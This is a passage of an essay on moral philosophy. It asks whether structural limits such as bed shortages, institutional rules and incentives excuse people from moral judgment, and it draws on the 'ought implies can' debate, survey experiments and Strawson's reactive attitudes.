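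We can also ask why the arrangement persists, and attitudes may matter a good deal there. Trounstine's homeowners need not be racist to keep their land-use rules, but somebody wanted those rules in the first place. *Social structural explanation* suggests that explanations based on incentives and on attitudes are probably both useful for many problems, since incentives often shape attitudes and attitudes help keep the incentives in place. The survey also reports Zheng's argument that moral commitments influence which factor people select as *the* cause. We tend to pick the factor we are prepared to change and treat the rest as background. If so, someone who says "the structure caused it" may already have assumed that the individuals could not reasonably have acted differently, and cannot then use the explanation to prove it.

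### How strong a limit is

Logical and mathematical limits are the strongest structural limits. Ten people cannot each have a separate chair when there are only nine, however hard they try, and theorems about what AI systems can achieve establish limits of the same kind. But a mathematical limit holds only under its conditions, and in this example someone chose the number of chairs and the rule against sharing.

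Physical limits depend more on time. In a chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), Haslanger discusses classrooms where desks bolted to the floor in rows keep students from talking in a circle. She observes that a chair can be unbolted. A teacher cannot do that in the middle of a lesson, but the school could do it over the summer.

Institutional limits come in two forms that people easily confuse. Some rules give a person a power that others lack. When Haslanger's son was a child, his friend Aidan could have written his own name on a school permission slip, but he could not have given permission, because only a parent had the authority. Other rules only attach a penalty or disapproval to an act. Clyde, a subject of the Queen who follows royal etiquette, could rudely stay seated when she enters the room, although Haslanger says he has no choice but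 to stand. An official who says "the rules did not let me" may have been literally unable to act, like Aidan, or able to act but only at the risk of a penalty or disapproval, like Clyde.

The weakest limits are incentives, which make an option harder to choose without ruling it out. Ross gives the example of someone with little money or time who has to walk one, three or five miles to buy fresh food while a fast-food restaurant is nearby. Each extra mile makes the healthy choice harder, though still possible in some sense. She calls such a structure a strong constraint, and uses the term "extreme constraint" for a structure that leaves only one possible outcome.

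This resembles Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's division between hard and soft constraints, but they sort constraints mainly by source, so institutions count as soft because people can change them over time. Ross sorts constraints by how much they leave a particular person able to do. A bus timetable is a soft constraint because a council can rewrite it, but on a Monday morning it may still leave Jason with no way to get to work. People who call a structural limit "only a human arrangement" are often thinking about its source, while people who call it inescapable are thinking about someone like Jason, so both can be right about the same timetable.

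### Unwilling and unable

Many supposed limits are facts about what people want. Estlund imagines a man who dumps his household rubbish by the side of the road and, when someone objects, says that he cannot bring himself to stop. Estlund thinks the man still has a duty to stop. On his account, a person is able to do something when he would tend to succeed if he tried and did not give up. The man can carry a bag to a bin as well as anyone, so he is able to stop but does not want to. He would be just as able to stop if the whole town felt the same way. Likewise, selfishness does not make people unable to act unselfishly, even if it is part of human nature.

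One objection is that the test counts too many people as able. Someone with a severe phobia of water might swim well if she tried, but the phobia prevents her from trying, so it would be harsh to say that she is able to rescue a drowning child. Estlund can treat phobias and compulsions as special cases without including ordinary reluctance, although the boundary will be hard to draw. David Wiens argues that a lack of motivation can limit what justice demands of a person who has made a good-faith effort to overcome it and failed. This limit would not apply to the man with the rubbish, who has made no such effort, but it might apply to an addict.

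As Silva's account allows, other people's unwillingness can limit what I am able to bring about, though my own cannot. Suppose a hundred homeowners must vote on cheaper housing and all of them oppose it. Each can truthfully say that the measure would have failed whatever she did, but together they could have passed it. Their statements do not show that nobody could have avoided the result, because each takes the other ninety-nine votes as given. Each homeowner was also able to vote for the measure, even though it would have failed anyway.

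Large sacrifices should also be treated separately from structural limits. If Larry had given up work instead of Lisa, the family would have had less to live on, and few people would say that the couple were obliged to accept that. But their reason would be that it was too much to ask, which is a moral judgment about how much people must sacrifice. Saying that the couple had no other option hides that judgment and makes it harder to dispute. A clerk who takes bribes to buy a better car could also say that he had no other option.

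Incentives therefore do not support the premise that nobody could have avoided the failure, though a person who had enough to lose by avoiding it may be excused. The same is true of penalties for breaking a rule. Physical shortages and rules about authority can support the premise for a particular person at a particular time. A mathematical limit supports it for everyone, but only while its conditions hold and nobody could have changed them. Jason may have had no way to reach the factory by six. His manager said there was no other shift, which someone could check against the rota, but even if that was true, the manager might have let him start late. The city cancelled the route to save money, so it had at least considered keeping it.

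## Whether anyone can be obliged to do the impossible

Even if a structural limit left everyone unable to avoid some failure, the inability argument would still depend on its next premise, that moral judgment applies only to what somebody could have avoided. People who defend that premise usually appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can". Most moral philosophers accept the principle in some form, and many associate it with Immanuel Kant, though scholars dispute how firmly he held it. Philosophers who accept it disagree about why it is true, and some of their explanations imply that an impossible demand could not be a category mistake.

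### Ability, opportunity and time

The slogan leaves open what counts as being able, and when. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, gives a precise version, on which an agent who has an obligation at a given time to do something has, at that time, both the ability and the opportunity to do it. Ability consists of the necessary skills, physical capacities and knowledge, and opportunity is a situation that allows the agent to use them. A good chess player may have the ability to beat a rival but no opportunity, because the rival refuses to play. The night nurses at the ten-bed clinic have the ability to admit a patient, since they do it ten times that evening, but they lack the opportunity to admit the other four patients.

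Vranas doesn't count every obstacle as an inability. A woman who cannot bring herself to reach into a cesspool for her wallet is still able to do it, in his sense, and so is someone who would die in the attempt. He also applies the principle to obligations that other considerations may outweigh, whereas most philosophers apply it only to what an agent ought to do all things considered. On his version, the nurse has no duty to admit an eleventh patient, not even an outweighed one.

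The principle links what an agent ought to do at a given time to what she can do at that same time, so being unable to do something now does not show that she was never obliged to do it. A traveller with an evening appointment in another city can keep it as long as she can still catch her noon flight. Once she misses the flight she can't, and on this principle her obligation ends then, but she did have it that morning.

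Kühler (2015), in *Demanding the Impossible*, finds it odd to say that someone "can" now do what she will only be able to do later. He objects that, by that reasoning, a three-year-old can already drive a car. He would say instead that a person who has to present a paper next week must be able to present it then, and that she has a further duty to prepare it beforehand. The two views seem to give the same verdict in most cases. On either view, someone who spends the week at the cinema instead of preparing has done something wrong before the day of the talk.

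### Vranas's argument from reasons

Vranas thinks the principle is true because of what the concepts mean, as it is true that an uncle is male. His argument has three premises:

1. If an agent has an obligation to do something, the agent has a reason to do it.
2. If an agent has a reason to do something, doing it is a potential action of that agent.
3. If something is a potential action of an agent, the agent can do it.

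The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Remarks such as "you ought to feel grateful to her; she saved your daughter's life" cast doubt on the first. People cannot produce gratitude on demand, and it is not clear that the remark gives the listener a reason to *do* anything. Vranas replies that the speaker may mean that the listener should express thanks and try to become more grateful over time, which most people can do. Or the speaker may mean only that gratitude would be fitting, which does not ascribe an obligation to act. This is a reasonable defence of the premise, but it narrows the principle. The principle does not apply if someone says that sick people ought not to go home untreated and means only that it is bad when they do.

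The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Vranas admits may be more controversial than the principle itself. Suppose a debtor has to repay a bank by nine o'clock, and a thief robs him at ten to nine. It is natural to say that he still has a reason to pay by nine, namely that he owes the money, even though he can't. Anyone who thinks people can still have obligations they are no longer able to meet will probably think the same of reasons. Bart Streumer has defended the principle with arguments about reasons and deliberation, but Henne, Semler and colleagues contend that those arguments fail in *Against Some Recent Arguments for ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’* (2019).

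Vranas makes the third premise true by definition. He calls something a potential action only if the agent can do it, so lifting a truck with his bare hands is conceivable but not a potential action for him. This definition makes the second premise harder to accept. Vranas says that premise sounds almost like a tautology to him, because reasons for action must concern actions just as reasons for belief concern beliefs. But lifting a truck is an action too, and the comparison doesn't show that the agent must be able to perform the action. The argument is useful because it locates the disagreement, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who already doubts the principle.

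### Nonsense, a false assumption or an unfair demand

Kühler denies that the principle "ought implies can" is part of the meaning of "ought". If it were, he says, telling someone to do what she cannot do would be as incomprehensible as calling someone a married bachelor. Yet we understand impossible demands well enough to reject them as inappropriate, as we usually do.

This reply works well against anyone who says that impossible demands are gibberish, but less well against Vranas. People can understand a claim without noticing that the concepts rule it out. Vranas gives an example of an entailment that takes some thought, which is that if A is sufficient for a condition necessary for B, then B is sufficient for a condition necessary for A. Someone could deny this without talking gibberish. We understand even "married bachelor" well enough to say confidently that there are none.

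On a middle view, which Kühler traces to Peter Strawson and R. M. Hare, "ought" *presupposes* "can", as "George stopped smoking" presupposes that he used to smoke. "The nurse ought to admit all fourteen patients" would then be neither true nor false while there are only ten beds. We could still understand it as saying what she ought to do if she could.

Kühler thinks this is the most plausible way to make the principle a matter of concepts, but he rejects it too. If a description doesn't match the world, the description is wrong, but if the world doesn't match an "ought", the world should change. An obligation that nobody can fulfil just goes unfulfilled. He infers that obligations are neither true nor false, and that the principle is therefore a moral norm. The norm is that, other things being equal, we should consider a demand unfair when the person it is made of cannot meet it.

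Kühler's inference is stronger than his proposal about fairness requires. People say "it's true that I ought to visit my mother", and many philosophers think such remarks can be literally true, as Kühler knows. His proposal does not depend on denying this, since it could be true that someone ought to keep a promise and still be unfair to insist that they do. The proposal also has a practical advantage, because a norm of fairness can treat different obstacles differently. Kühler's examples include a singer with a cold, a man who never received the email asking him to collect a friend, someone too frightened of heights to rescue a cat, and a person who hands over his wallet at gunpoint. Philosophers who treat the principle as a conceptual truth disagree about which of these count as "cannot". On Kühler's view, we can simply ask what it would be fair to demand in each case.

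Walter Sinnott-Armstrong proposed a weaker reading of "ought implies can" in 1984. It is usually pointless to tell people to do what they can't, so when a speaker says "you ought to", listeners assume that the speaker thinks they can. The speaker can cancel that suggestion by adding "though I know you can't". On this reading, saying that someone ought to do the impossible may be misleading, but it need not be false.

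Only the conceptual and presupposition readings could make an impossible demand a category mistake, because a demand can be unfair or pointless and still make sense. Even the conceptual reading gives the charge little support. It implies that "the nurse ought to admit all fourteen" is false and its negation true, and the negation sounds fine, as it did for the clinic. The presupposition reading seems to predict that both the sentence and its negation should sound odd, which is some evidence against it.

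### Broken promises and closed wards

The hardest cases for the principle are *culpable inabilities*, in which people make themselves unable to do what they ought to do. Vranas opens his paper with a student who went to the movies instead of writing an essay due at nine the next morning. At 8:57 he tells his professor that he no longer has to hand it in, because he cannot. The professor answers that this would "make a joke of morality", because people could escape any unwanted duty by making themselves unable to fulfil it. In a related example, a man who has promised to marry a woman in Boston at nine boards a plane to Seattle at half past eight.

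Vranas accepts that the student and the bridegroom lose their original obligations once they can no longer fulfil them. But they usually acquire new ones. The bridegroom owes the woman at least an apology, and the debtor must repay the bank as soon as he can. They can also still be judged for what they did earlier. The student, for example, could have written the essay the night before and chose not to.

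Vranas's main argument that an obligation ends as soon as it can't be met concerns a rare book. You have promised to return it to a friend by nine, but you have lost it in a distant country. At half past eight you get the chance to buy the only other copy, which would please her just as much. Clearly you ought to buy it and give it to her. If the old obligation had survived, you would now have a duty to give her the first copy and another to give her the second, and Vranas finds it evident that you don't have both. An opponent could reply that you owe her the second copy precisely because you still owe her the first and can't produce it. This reasoning is familiar from debts, although Vranas's description of the case also seems natural.

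He adds that everyone agrees the student has no obligation at 9:01 to hand in an essay by nine, and asks what ended the obligation if it still held at 8:59. Perhaps the student might still have typed the essay at superhuman speed at 8:59, but it would be strange for a duty to depend on that. A critic might say more simply that the deadline ended the obligation. The dispute is therefore about a few minutes in the student's case, or half an hour in the bridegroom's, and both sides can agree that the student and the bridegroom behaved badly.

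For the clinic the interval is a year, but the dispute matters just as little to whether anyone can criticize the board. Suppose that when it had sixteen beds, the board had a duty to keep enough for the patients it could expect. It could have done so, and if it closed six beds anyway, it violated that duty last year. Vranas's principle does not cancel that violation tonight. Kühler would reach the same result because he thinks an inability that someone brings about on purpose need not excuse them. On either view, the board cannot excuse itself to the families by saying "we had only ten beds." The two sides would disagree only about whether the board is still obliged to provide fourteen beds tonight, or is now obliged to do other things instead, such as finding places elsewhere and paying for transport.

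But the board may not be much like the bridegroom. He knew that he could not be in two cities at nine o'clock, whereas the board might have closed the beds after a careful forecast that ten would be enough, or to keep the dialysis unit open. Kühler distinguishes people who disable themselves intentionally, negligently and accidentally. In his example, we should judge a driver who cannot stop at a red light differently if he sabotaged his own brakes than if the metal wore out. To know which description fits the board, we would need to know what it expected and what its alternatives were. The nurses did not close any beds, so their inability is not culpable even if the board's is, and it would be a mistake to blame them because "the clinic" brought the shortage on itself.

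### Three senses of "ought"

The student asks how his professor can advise him to do something the professor knows is impossible for him. The professor replies that he is only remarking on an obligation, not giving advice. They are using "ought" in different senses, and much of the disagreement about the principle arises in the same way.

In the *ideal* sense, "ought" describes how things should be. Vranas's example is "Everyone ought to be happy," which gives nobody an obligation. Few people would withdraw it on learning that universal happiness is impossible, and the principle that "ought" implies "can" does not hold for this sense. Zheng's climbing instructor relies on a standard of this kind when showing a climber a move that is beyond the climber's ability.

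In the *deliberative* sense, "ought" answers the question "what shall I do?", and the principle is most convincing here. A nurse choosing among fourteen patients at midnight needs to know which ten to admit and what to tell the rest. Telling her to admit all fourteen doesn't help her. Kühler agrees that a demand intended to guide action usually has no point if the person cannot act on it, though he would call this a practical failure, not a conceptual one. He also notes that there may be good reason to keep up a demand that someone cannot meet yet but could later, as the board might next year.

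We use another sense of "ought" as a basis for praise and blame, usually when looking back. Blame then depends on whether the person had a fair chance to avoid the failure at some point, not only on what they could do at the moment of failure. If a friend asks Kühler in the morning for a lift to the airport that afternoon, and he wrecks his own car at noon to get out of it, it seems fair to blame him for not turning up, but not if the car breaks down by itself.

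Turri (2017), in *How “ought” exceeds but implies “can”*, proposes that a single "ought" claim can both describe a responsibility and encourage someone to fulfil it. On this view, "ought implies can" is false as a principle about responsibilities, because these can exceed a person's abilities. It is still legitimate as a principle about encouragement, because it isn't worthwhile to encourage people to do what they can't. Two of his experiments supported the theory, and a third gave further evidence about the main purpose of "ought" claims.

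The inability argument needs a principle that covers all moral judgment, including judgments in the ideal sense, and "ought implies can" does not cover all of it. The principle can show that a demand on the night nurse is useless or unfair, but this does not show that nothing bad happened to the four patients.

### What people say about impossible duties

Since philosophers have often claimed to be describing the ordinary meaning of "ought", psychologists and philosophers have tested how people use it. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) reports eight experiments with 846 Americans recruited online. In the first, 80 people read about Walter, who has promised to pick up Brown from the airport but can't, because of a car accident in one version and clinical depression in the other. They then chose one of four statements combining "obligated" or "not obligated"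 with "able" or "not able". In the accident version 80% chose "obligated but not able", and in the depression version 88% did. Random choice would have produced 25%.

The result held up in other stories. In one, a lifeguard cannot reach two distant swimmers in time, and 93% of participants said she had a duty to rescue both but was unable to. In another, a man in a park sees a girl drowning, and no human being could swim fast enough to save her; 95% said he ought to save her but couldn't. Judgments of blame differed in the last experiment, where one group judged whether Walter was obligated after his accident and another judged whether he was blameworthy. In the first group, 85% chose "obligated but unable", while 97% of the second chose "not blameworthy and unable". Buckwalter and Turri conclude that people ordinarily reject "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can".

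But people do sometimes blame those who have made themselves unable to act. Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*. In their story, Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version, his car breaks down on the way. In the other, he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45, too late to arrive by noon. Participants read both versions and rated whether it was still true at 11:45 that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. Most (68%) disagreed when the car had broken down, but 60% agreed when Adams had stayed at home on purpose. In a second experiment, judgments about what the agent ought to do correlated with judgments of blame but not with judgments of ability.

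Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that Buckwalter and Turri's question had misled people. In the story, Walter makes a promise and then has an accident. Someone might choose "obligated, but not able" as a summary of those events without thinking that the obligation survives. They gave the story to 123 people. With the original wording, 88% chose "obligated, but not able". When the options were "obligated, even if not able" and "not obligated, because not able", only 5% chose the first and 88% chose the second. When the original words were reversed ("not able, but obligated"), the responses split almost evenly. In a second study, they asked 31 people who had chosen "obligated, but not able" whether they meant that Walter was *still* obligated after the accident, and 23 said no.

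They then retold four of the stories and asked more clearly whether the person was still obligated "under these circumstances". They also made the inability harder to overlook, for example by paralysing a character's whole body instead of only his legs.

| Story | "Obligated but unable" (Buckwalter and Turri) | "Not obligated" (Kurthy and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Walter's accident on the day of the airport trip | 80% | 99% |
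| Playground worker, suddenly paralysed, who sees broken glass | 88% or 98%, depending on the wording | 86% |
| Lifeguard who can reach only one of two swimmers | 93% | 79% |
| Bystander, suddenly paralysed, who sees a girl drowning | 88% | 73% |

The new options might have steered people by offering inability as a reason. To check, Kurthy and colleagues removed the "because" and "even if" clauses for half the participants in the playground study, and 84% still said the worker was not obligated. Many of those who disagreed seem to have had another duty in mind. Several said the lifeguard should at least try to reach both swimmers, which she could do.

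The criticism of the original question is convincing for Walter, who was able to drive when he made his promise. It is less convincing for two of Buckwalter and Turri's other cases. In one, the bystander's legs had been paralysed since birth, and 95% of participants still chose "ought but unable". In the other, described above, no human could have swum fast enough. Participants cannot have meant that the bystander was obligated until he lost the ability, because he never had it. They may still have been summarizing a story with a duty and an obstacle in it, but Kurthy and colleagues did not retest either case. Kurthy and colleagues also did not test cases like that of Adams staying at home, and they limit their conclusion to inability that is not self-imposed.

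A later and larger study does not settle the matter. In *"Ought Implies Can," Framing Effects, and "Empirical Refutations"*, Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi asked 1,070 people about a passenger who stays seated on a full train when someone on crutches boards. In the "unable" version, the passenger is asleep. Participants tended to agree that even the sleeping passenger ought to give up the seat, and agreed more strongly when the passenger was "you" than when it was "Alex". But participants also tended to agree that the sleeping passenger *can* give up the seat (median 5 on a seven-point scale). Each participant rated only one of the two statements, so the study could not show whether anyone would assert "ought" while denying "can".

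### What a survey can settle

Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, use existing experiments to argue that the principle is not a conceptual truth. If "bachelor" entails "male", they say, then competent speakers who know that Pat is not male will deny that Pat is a bachelor. But most people who read about Adams staying at home knew that he could not reach the restaurant by noon and still said he ought to meet Brown there. One participant explained, "Adams won't be ABLE to but he still OUGHT to."

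The conceptual reading is a claim about what a common word means, so survey results are relevant to it, and this one counts against it. But 60% is far from unanimous. If 60% of speakers called some women bachelors, we might suspect that the word had more than one sense before concluding that it never implied "male". "Ought" plausibly does have more than one sense. Some participants may have been judging what Adams should do at 11:45, and others whether he had a good excuse. Henne and colleagues object that philosophers who fall back on a special "ought" of their own need to explain what it means and why it should matter to anyone else. That is a fair objection to a sense invented to protect the principle, but using "ought" to give practical advice is ordinary usage.

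Kissinger-Knox and colleagues conclude more modestly that the principle isn't intuitive and philosophers must argue for it. They don't think the data refute it, partly because an obligation should not depend on whether the sleeper is "you" or Alex. The same caution applies to results that favour the principle. Changing the connectives moved the proportion who called Walter obligated from 88% to 5%, so neither figure reliably measures what people believe about impossible duties in general.

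Surveys have even less bearing on Kühler's version of the principle. If the principle is a norm of fairness, a survey can measure what people consider fair, but they might be wrong. The stories also concern individuals with a promise to keep, a job to do or a stranger to rescue. None involves an institution, such as a board that closed a ward, so applying the results about Adams to an institution is an inference.

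The findings on blame are more consistent. On a seven-point scale, average blame for Walter after his accident was 1.95 in Buckwalter and Turri's first experiment and 1.47 in Kurthy and colleagues' version, though the two groups seemed to disagree completely about his obligation. The exceptions fit the idea that blame requires a fair chance to have done better. Participants blamed the depressed Walter much more, at 4.49, but only 32% of them thought he was literally unable to go to the airport. Buckwalter and Turri see this as a sign of the stigma of mental illness, and it is a reminder that a judgment about who was "able" can itself be unjust.

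They also suggest a reason why "ought implies can" attracts people. When we want to excuse someone who has blamelessly broken a rule, we tend to say they didn't break it, which psychologists call excuse validation. Kurthy and colleagues concede that this might explain some of their own results. Someone who sympathizes with the night nurse could similarly conclude that because she is not to blame, nobody owed those four patients a bed. She is not to blame, but whether anyone owed them a bed depends on what the board could have done a year earlier.

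## Calling something bad, calling it wrong, and blaming someone

In the inability argument, "moral judgment" covers several kinds of judgment. These have different conditions, so a structural limit undermines some and has no bearing on others.

### Four judgments about one night

The simplest judgment is that an outcome was bad. The serious harm to one of the four patients would have been just as bad if a flood had closed the clinic.

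Calling an *act* wrong requires an agent who did something morality forbids or failed to do something it requires. Telling a sick man that he isn't ill is wrong even if the hospital has no free beds. But whether the nurse did wrong by sending him home when there was no bed for him depends on whether "ought" implies "can".

We can also find fault with someone's character or attitudes. Suppose a nurse chose strictly by medical need, but was pleased that a neighbour she disliked was among the four she sent home. Her choice was right, but her pleasure counts against her. As *moral responsibility and evil* explains, the philosopher Gary Watson argued in 1996 that moral responsibility has "two faces". One of them, *attributability*, fits this case. Conduct is attributable to a person when it expresses what that person values, so we can count it among their faults or merits.

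The other face of responsibility is *accountability*, or answerability, which is responsibility *to* someone. An agent is accountable for a failure when other people had a right to demand better and may now demand an explanation, an apology or a penalty. Because these demands can be a heavy burden on the agent, accountability seems to require that the agent had a fair chance to avoid the failure. Finding fault with an attitude does not obviously require such a chance. For example, we would think little better of the nurse's pleasure if she told us she could not help feeling it.

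Philosophers disagree about whether attributability is enough for blame. In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy contrasts attributionists, who think it is, with volitionists, who hold people responsible only for what depends on their choices. He favours the volitionists. A volitionist can agree that the nurse's pleasure is ugly but will blame her for it only if she had some choice about it. If the attributionists are right, we can blame someone for an attitude she could not have avoided, and the premise that moral judgment applies only to the avoidable fails even for blame, where it looked most plausible.

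### Justification, excuse and exemption

In his lecture *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), J. L. Austin distinguished between justifications and excuses. Someone accused of doing something bad offers a *justification* if he accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad in the circumstances, and an *excuse* if he admits that it was bad but denies that he was fully responsible. Watson (2012), in *La responsabilité et les limites du mal*, the French translation of a 1987 essay, discusses the resentment we feel when someone jostles us in a crowd. That person has a justification if he knew what he was doing but was responding to an emergency, and an excuse if somebody had pushed him.

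"The other ten were sicker than you" is a justification, and "the laboratory mixed up your chart" is an excuse. "There were no more beds" denies that the nurse did anything wrong if "ought" implies "can", and is an excuse if it doesn't. It clears her of blame either way, which may be why people rarely ask which they mean.

Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, drew a different line, between pleas about an act and pleas about the agent. "He didn't know", "he was pushed" and "they left him no alternative" are pleas about an act. They persuade us not to resent this injury, because it is consistent with the agent's having shown all the goodwill we could ask for, but we still see the agent as someone we could resent on another occasion. "He's only a child" is an *exemption*, a plea that the agent is not, or not yet, a proper object of demands for goodwill.

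Strawson puts "they left him no alternative" among the pleas about an act, and a structural limit on a person belongs there too. When we excuse the nurse because she had only ten beds, we hold her to a moral standard and find that she met it as far as she could. She would not need the excuse if moral judgment did not apply to her. So even where the inability argument clears someone, it does not show that judging that person was a category mistake. An exemption, which corresponds to the wrong-subject argument, is closer to what people mean by a category mistake.

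We can still make some moral judgments about people we exempt from blame. Watson observes that a child can be spiteful and a psychotic person hostile, so we can't be exempting them because they never show ill will. He suggests that we exempt them because resenting people means addressing a moral demand to them, which makes little sense if they cannot understand it. That seems right about very young children, and we can still say that what the child did was cruel.

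Exempting someone from responsibility can also injure them. Strawson's own examples of exemption include "he's a hopeless schizophrenic", and *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) reports objections to this from philosophers of disability and madness. One of them, Jules Holroyd, argues that an account that defines responsibility by existing practice is ill-equipped to accommodate the people that practice excludes. The nurse might similarly object to a defender who called her a mere cog, because a cog cannot do a job properly or badly, and she wanted people to hear that she had done hers properly.

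The following table applies these distinctions to the clinic, once we know that the nurses had only ten beds.

| Judgment | What it requires | After we find the limit |
|---|---|---|
| It was bad that four people went home untreated | Harm or loss to someone | Stands |
| The nurse acted wrongly in admitting only ten | A duty that she breached | Falls if "ought" implies "can"; otherwise open |
| The nurse is callous | An attitude that her conduct expresses | Needs other evidence, such as how she chose the four |
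| The nurse is to blame for the shortage | A wrong, responsibility for it, and no excuse | Falls |
| The nurse is to blame for telling a patient he was not ill | The same | Stands, because the shortage did not make her lie |
| The board is to blame for the shortage | The same | Open until we know what it could have done last year |

### Taking part in a relationship and managing a problem

Strawson thought that philosophers had paid too little attention to how much we care about other people's attitudes towards us. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will not resent it in the same way. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings *reactive attitudes*, which are responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show us. Indignation is the corresponding response on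 behalf of someone else, and guilt is the response to what we ourselves have done. In Strawson's view, being open to these feelings is part of having a relationship with another person.

He contrasted this *participant attitude* with the *objective attitude*, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. The objective attitude allows fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. We can fight or negotiate with someone we see this way, but we can't quarrel or reason with him.

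We mostly take this attitude towards people whom we regard as exempt. But as Strawson noted, we can also take it towards ordinary adults for a while, to escape the strain of involvement, to help with policy, or out of curiosity. Investigators of the laboratory's mix-up might take it, tracing where the charts went without asking whether anyone was careless. That may be the best way to prevent another mix-up, since staff who fear blame have a reason to hide mistakes. But their findings would not show that nobody was careless.

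On Strawson's argument, a full explanation of someone's conduct can still leave room for blame, though people sometimes infer the opposite from his contrast. He was replying to philosophers who feared that determinism, roughly the view that earlier causes settle everything people do, would make resentment irrational. He answered that we take the objective attitude to someone because they are incapable of ordinary relationships, or because we want relief or a better policy, and never because we have concluded that their behaviour had causes. He also argued that no consistent theory about the causes of behaviour could imply that everyone is abnormal or that nobody ever means any harm.

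A similar reply applies to structural explanations. At most, a shortage of beds excuses the nurse if it left her no alternative. It does not put her in the same position as a child or a person with delusions.

It is less clear how far the two attitudes exclude each other. Strawson called them profoundly opposed but not altogether exclusive. He admitted that parents, for example, combine them, because a young child is only gradually becoming someone to whom they can address demands. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to work out how far and why the attitudes are incompatible, and by his own account he failed. Strawson declined to take the problem further. Beglin (2024) notes wide agreement, in *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility*, that Strawson's account of the participant attitude is at best incomplete. It would therefore be rash to conclude from Strawson's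 contrast that people must choose between understanding an institution and blaming those who run it.

Strawson also argued that the advice to treat all offenders as objects of policy could only be addressed to the authorities. Likewise, if the clinic's board proposes that everyone stop looking for culprits and fix the system, the board can do that but the patients' families cannot, because they do not manage the clinic. They can complain to the people who do.

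### The case of Robert Harris

Watson tested Strawson's view on the case of Robert Harris, whose crimes and childhood were both extreme. In 1978 Harris and his brother took a car from two teenage boys in San Diego to use in a bank robbery, and Harris shot both boys dead. Afterwards he laughed about the killings. He ate a hamburger the boys had bought and scoffed at his brother for not joining him. Readers of this account usually feel outrage and want no further information.

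Harris's childhood complicates that reaction. His father beat him savagely, his mother came to reject him, and at fourteen he was in a federal youth prison. Watson found that we feel sympathy alongside our outrage when we learn this history, and see Harris as a victim as well as a perpetrator. According to Watson, we think "No wonder!" and not "It had to be!" We may also wonder what we would have become with the same parents, which makes it harder to condemn him from a position of superiority.

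Harris's case also raises a difficulty for Watson's suggestion about exemptions. If we exempt people who cannot take in a moral demand, we may have to exempt the worst murderers, since someone who laughs at a killing seems unable to take one in. *Moral responsibility and evil* describes the resulting paradox: the more extreme the evil, the more we want to blame the perpetrator, and the more we doubt that he is sane enough to be responsible. It proposes to resolve the paradox with Watson's two faces of responsibility. On that approach, Harris's cruelty can be attributable to him, as an expression of what he cared about, even if we doubt that he could answer to anyone for it. This seems to be an improvement, though it leaves open whether it is appropriate to resent Harris or only to be horrified by him.

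Harris could have taken the car and let the boys go, so his childhood was not a structural limit on what he could do that day. His history explains how he became a man who would choose to kill, whereas the number of beds explains why the nurse had no fourteenth place to offer. The clerks who take bribes because their office pays them badly are more like Harris, in that they could have refused. Their low pay may make us think "no wonder", and perhaps blame them less.

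A critic can reply that it hardly matters whether the childhood made the murders inevitable or merely caused them, since Harris chose neither his parents nor their effect on him. This is a serious objection to blaming anyone at all. But it gives no special protection to people who work inside institutions, because it applies equally to everyone, including the honest clerk who didn't choose the upbringing that made him honest. Honoré's *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance* describes how treating people as responsible relates to treating them as victims of circumstance as a puzzle for lawyers and ordinary people as well as philosophers. Harris's case shows why it is hard to solve the puzzle by choosing one of the two.

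### Whether explaining reduces blaming

Even if explaining an act does not logically exclude blame, it might weaken blame in practice. In *Accounting for Evil and Cruelty* (1999), the psychologists Arthur Miller, Anne Gordon and Amy Buddie argued that working out why someone did a cruel thing tends to soften attitudes towards the perpetrator. They also suggested that people find explanations from social psychology, which stress the situation, more exonerating than explanations from character.

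If they are right, the milder attitude is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who learns that a bank clerk handed over the money at gunpoint should blame her less. Blaming someone less is a mistake only if the explanation revealed no excuse, as might happen when people hear that a cruel manager was under pressure to meet a target. To tell these cases apart, we have to look at what the explanation showed about the person's options.

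Robert Woolfolk, John Doris and John Darley (2006) tested the effect of options more directly in three experiments. In their story, Bill discovers that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. Hijackers then seize the plane they are all on and order Bill to shoot Frank. The researchers varied how strongly the situation constrained Bill, and whether the order horrified him or he welcomed the chance to kill Frank. The more Bill embraced the killing, the more responsible participants held him, even when the coercion left him unable to do anything else.

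The participants did not treat Bill's inability to avoid the killing as settling whether he was responsible, which counts against the inability argument's premise as a description of how people judge. They may have called him "responsible" because of what the killing expressed about him, which is Watson's attributability. An attributionist would say they were right, while a volitionist would say they had confused a vicious wish with a culpable act. The experiments cannot show which view is correct, but they suggest that "nobody could have done otherwise" will not satisfy people who suspect that an official welcomed the limit.

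Explanations can also remove blame by leaving people out. In *The Mysterious Case of the Missing Perpetrators*, Ciurria (2020) discusses Rebecca Solnit's criticism of a poster from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention about women and alcohol. The poster listed injuries and violence, sexually transmitted diseases and unintended pregnancy among the risks of drinking too much, but did not mention men. Readers could come to think of rape as something alcohol does to women. Alcohol may well be part of the explanation, but an account that mentions only the victim's drinking makes it hard to ask who attacked her.

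Ciurria draws a related lesson from Kate Manne's work on misogyny. If misogyny is a deep hatred of all women, a man accused of it will naturally deny it and can claim to know his own feelings best. Manne instead defines misogyny as conduct that enforces a social order in which men dominate, whatever the man feels. On her definition, the women he harms can observe the evidence. Something similar holds for institutions. If only malice counted against the clinic's board, its members could clear themselves by sincerely reporting good intentions, even if a careless forecast of demand had done all the damage.

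### What blame is for

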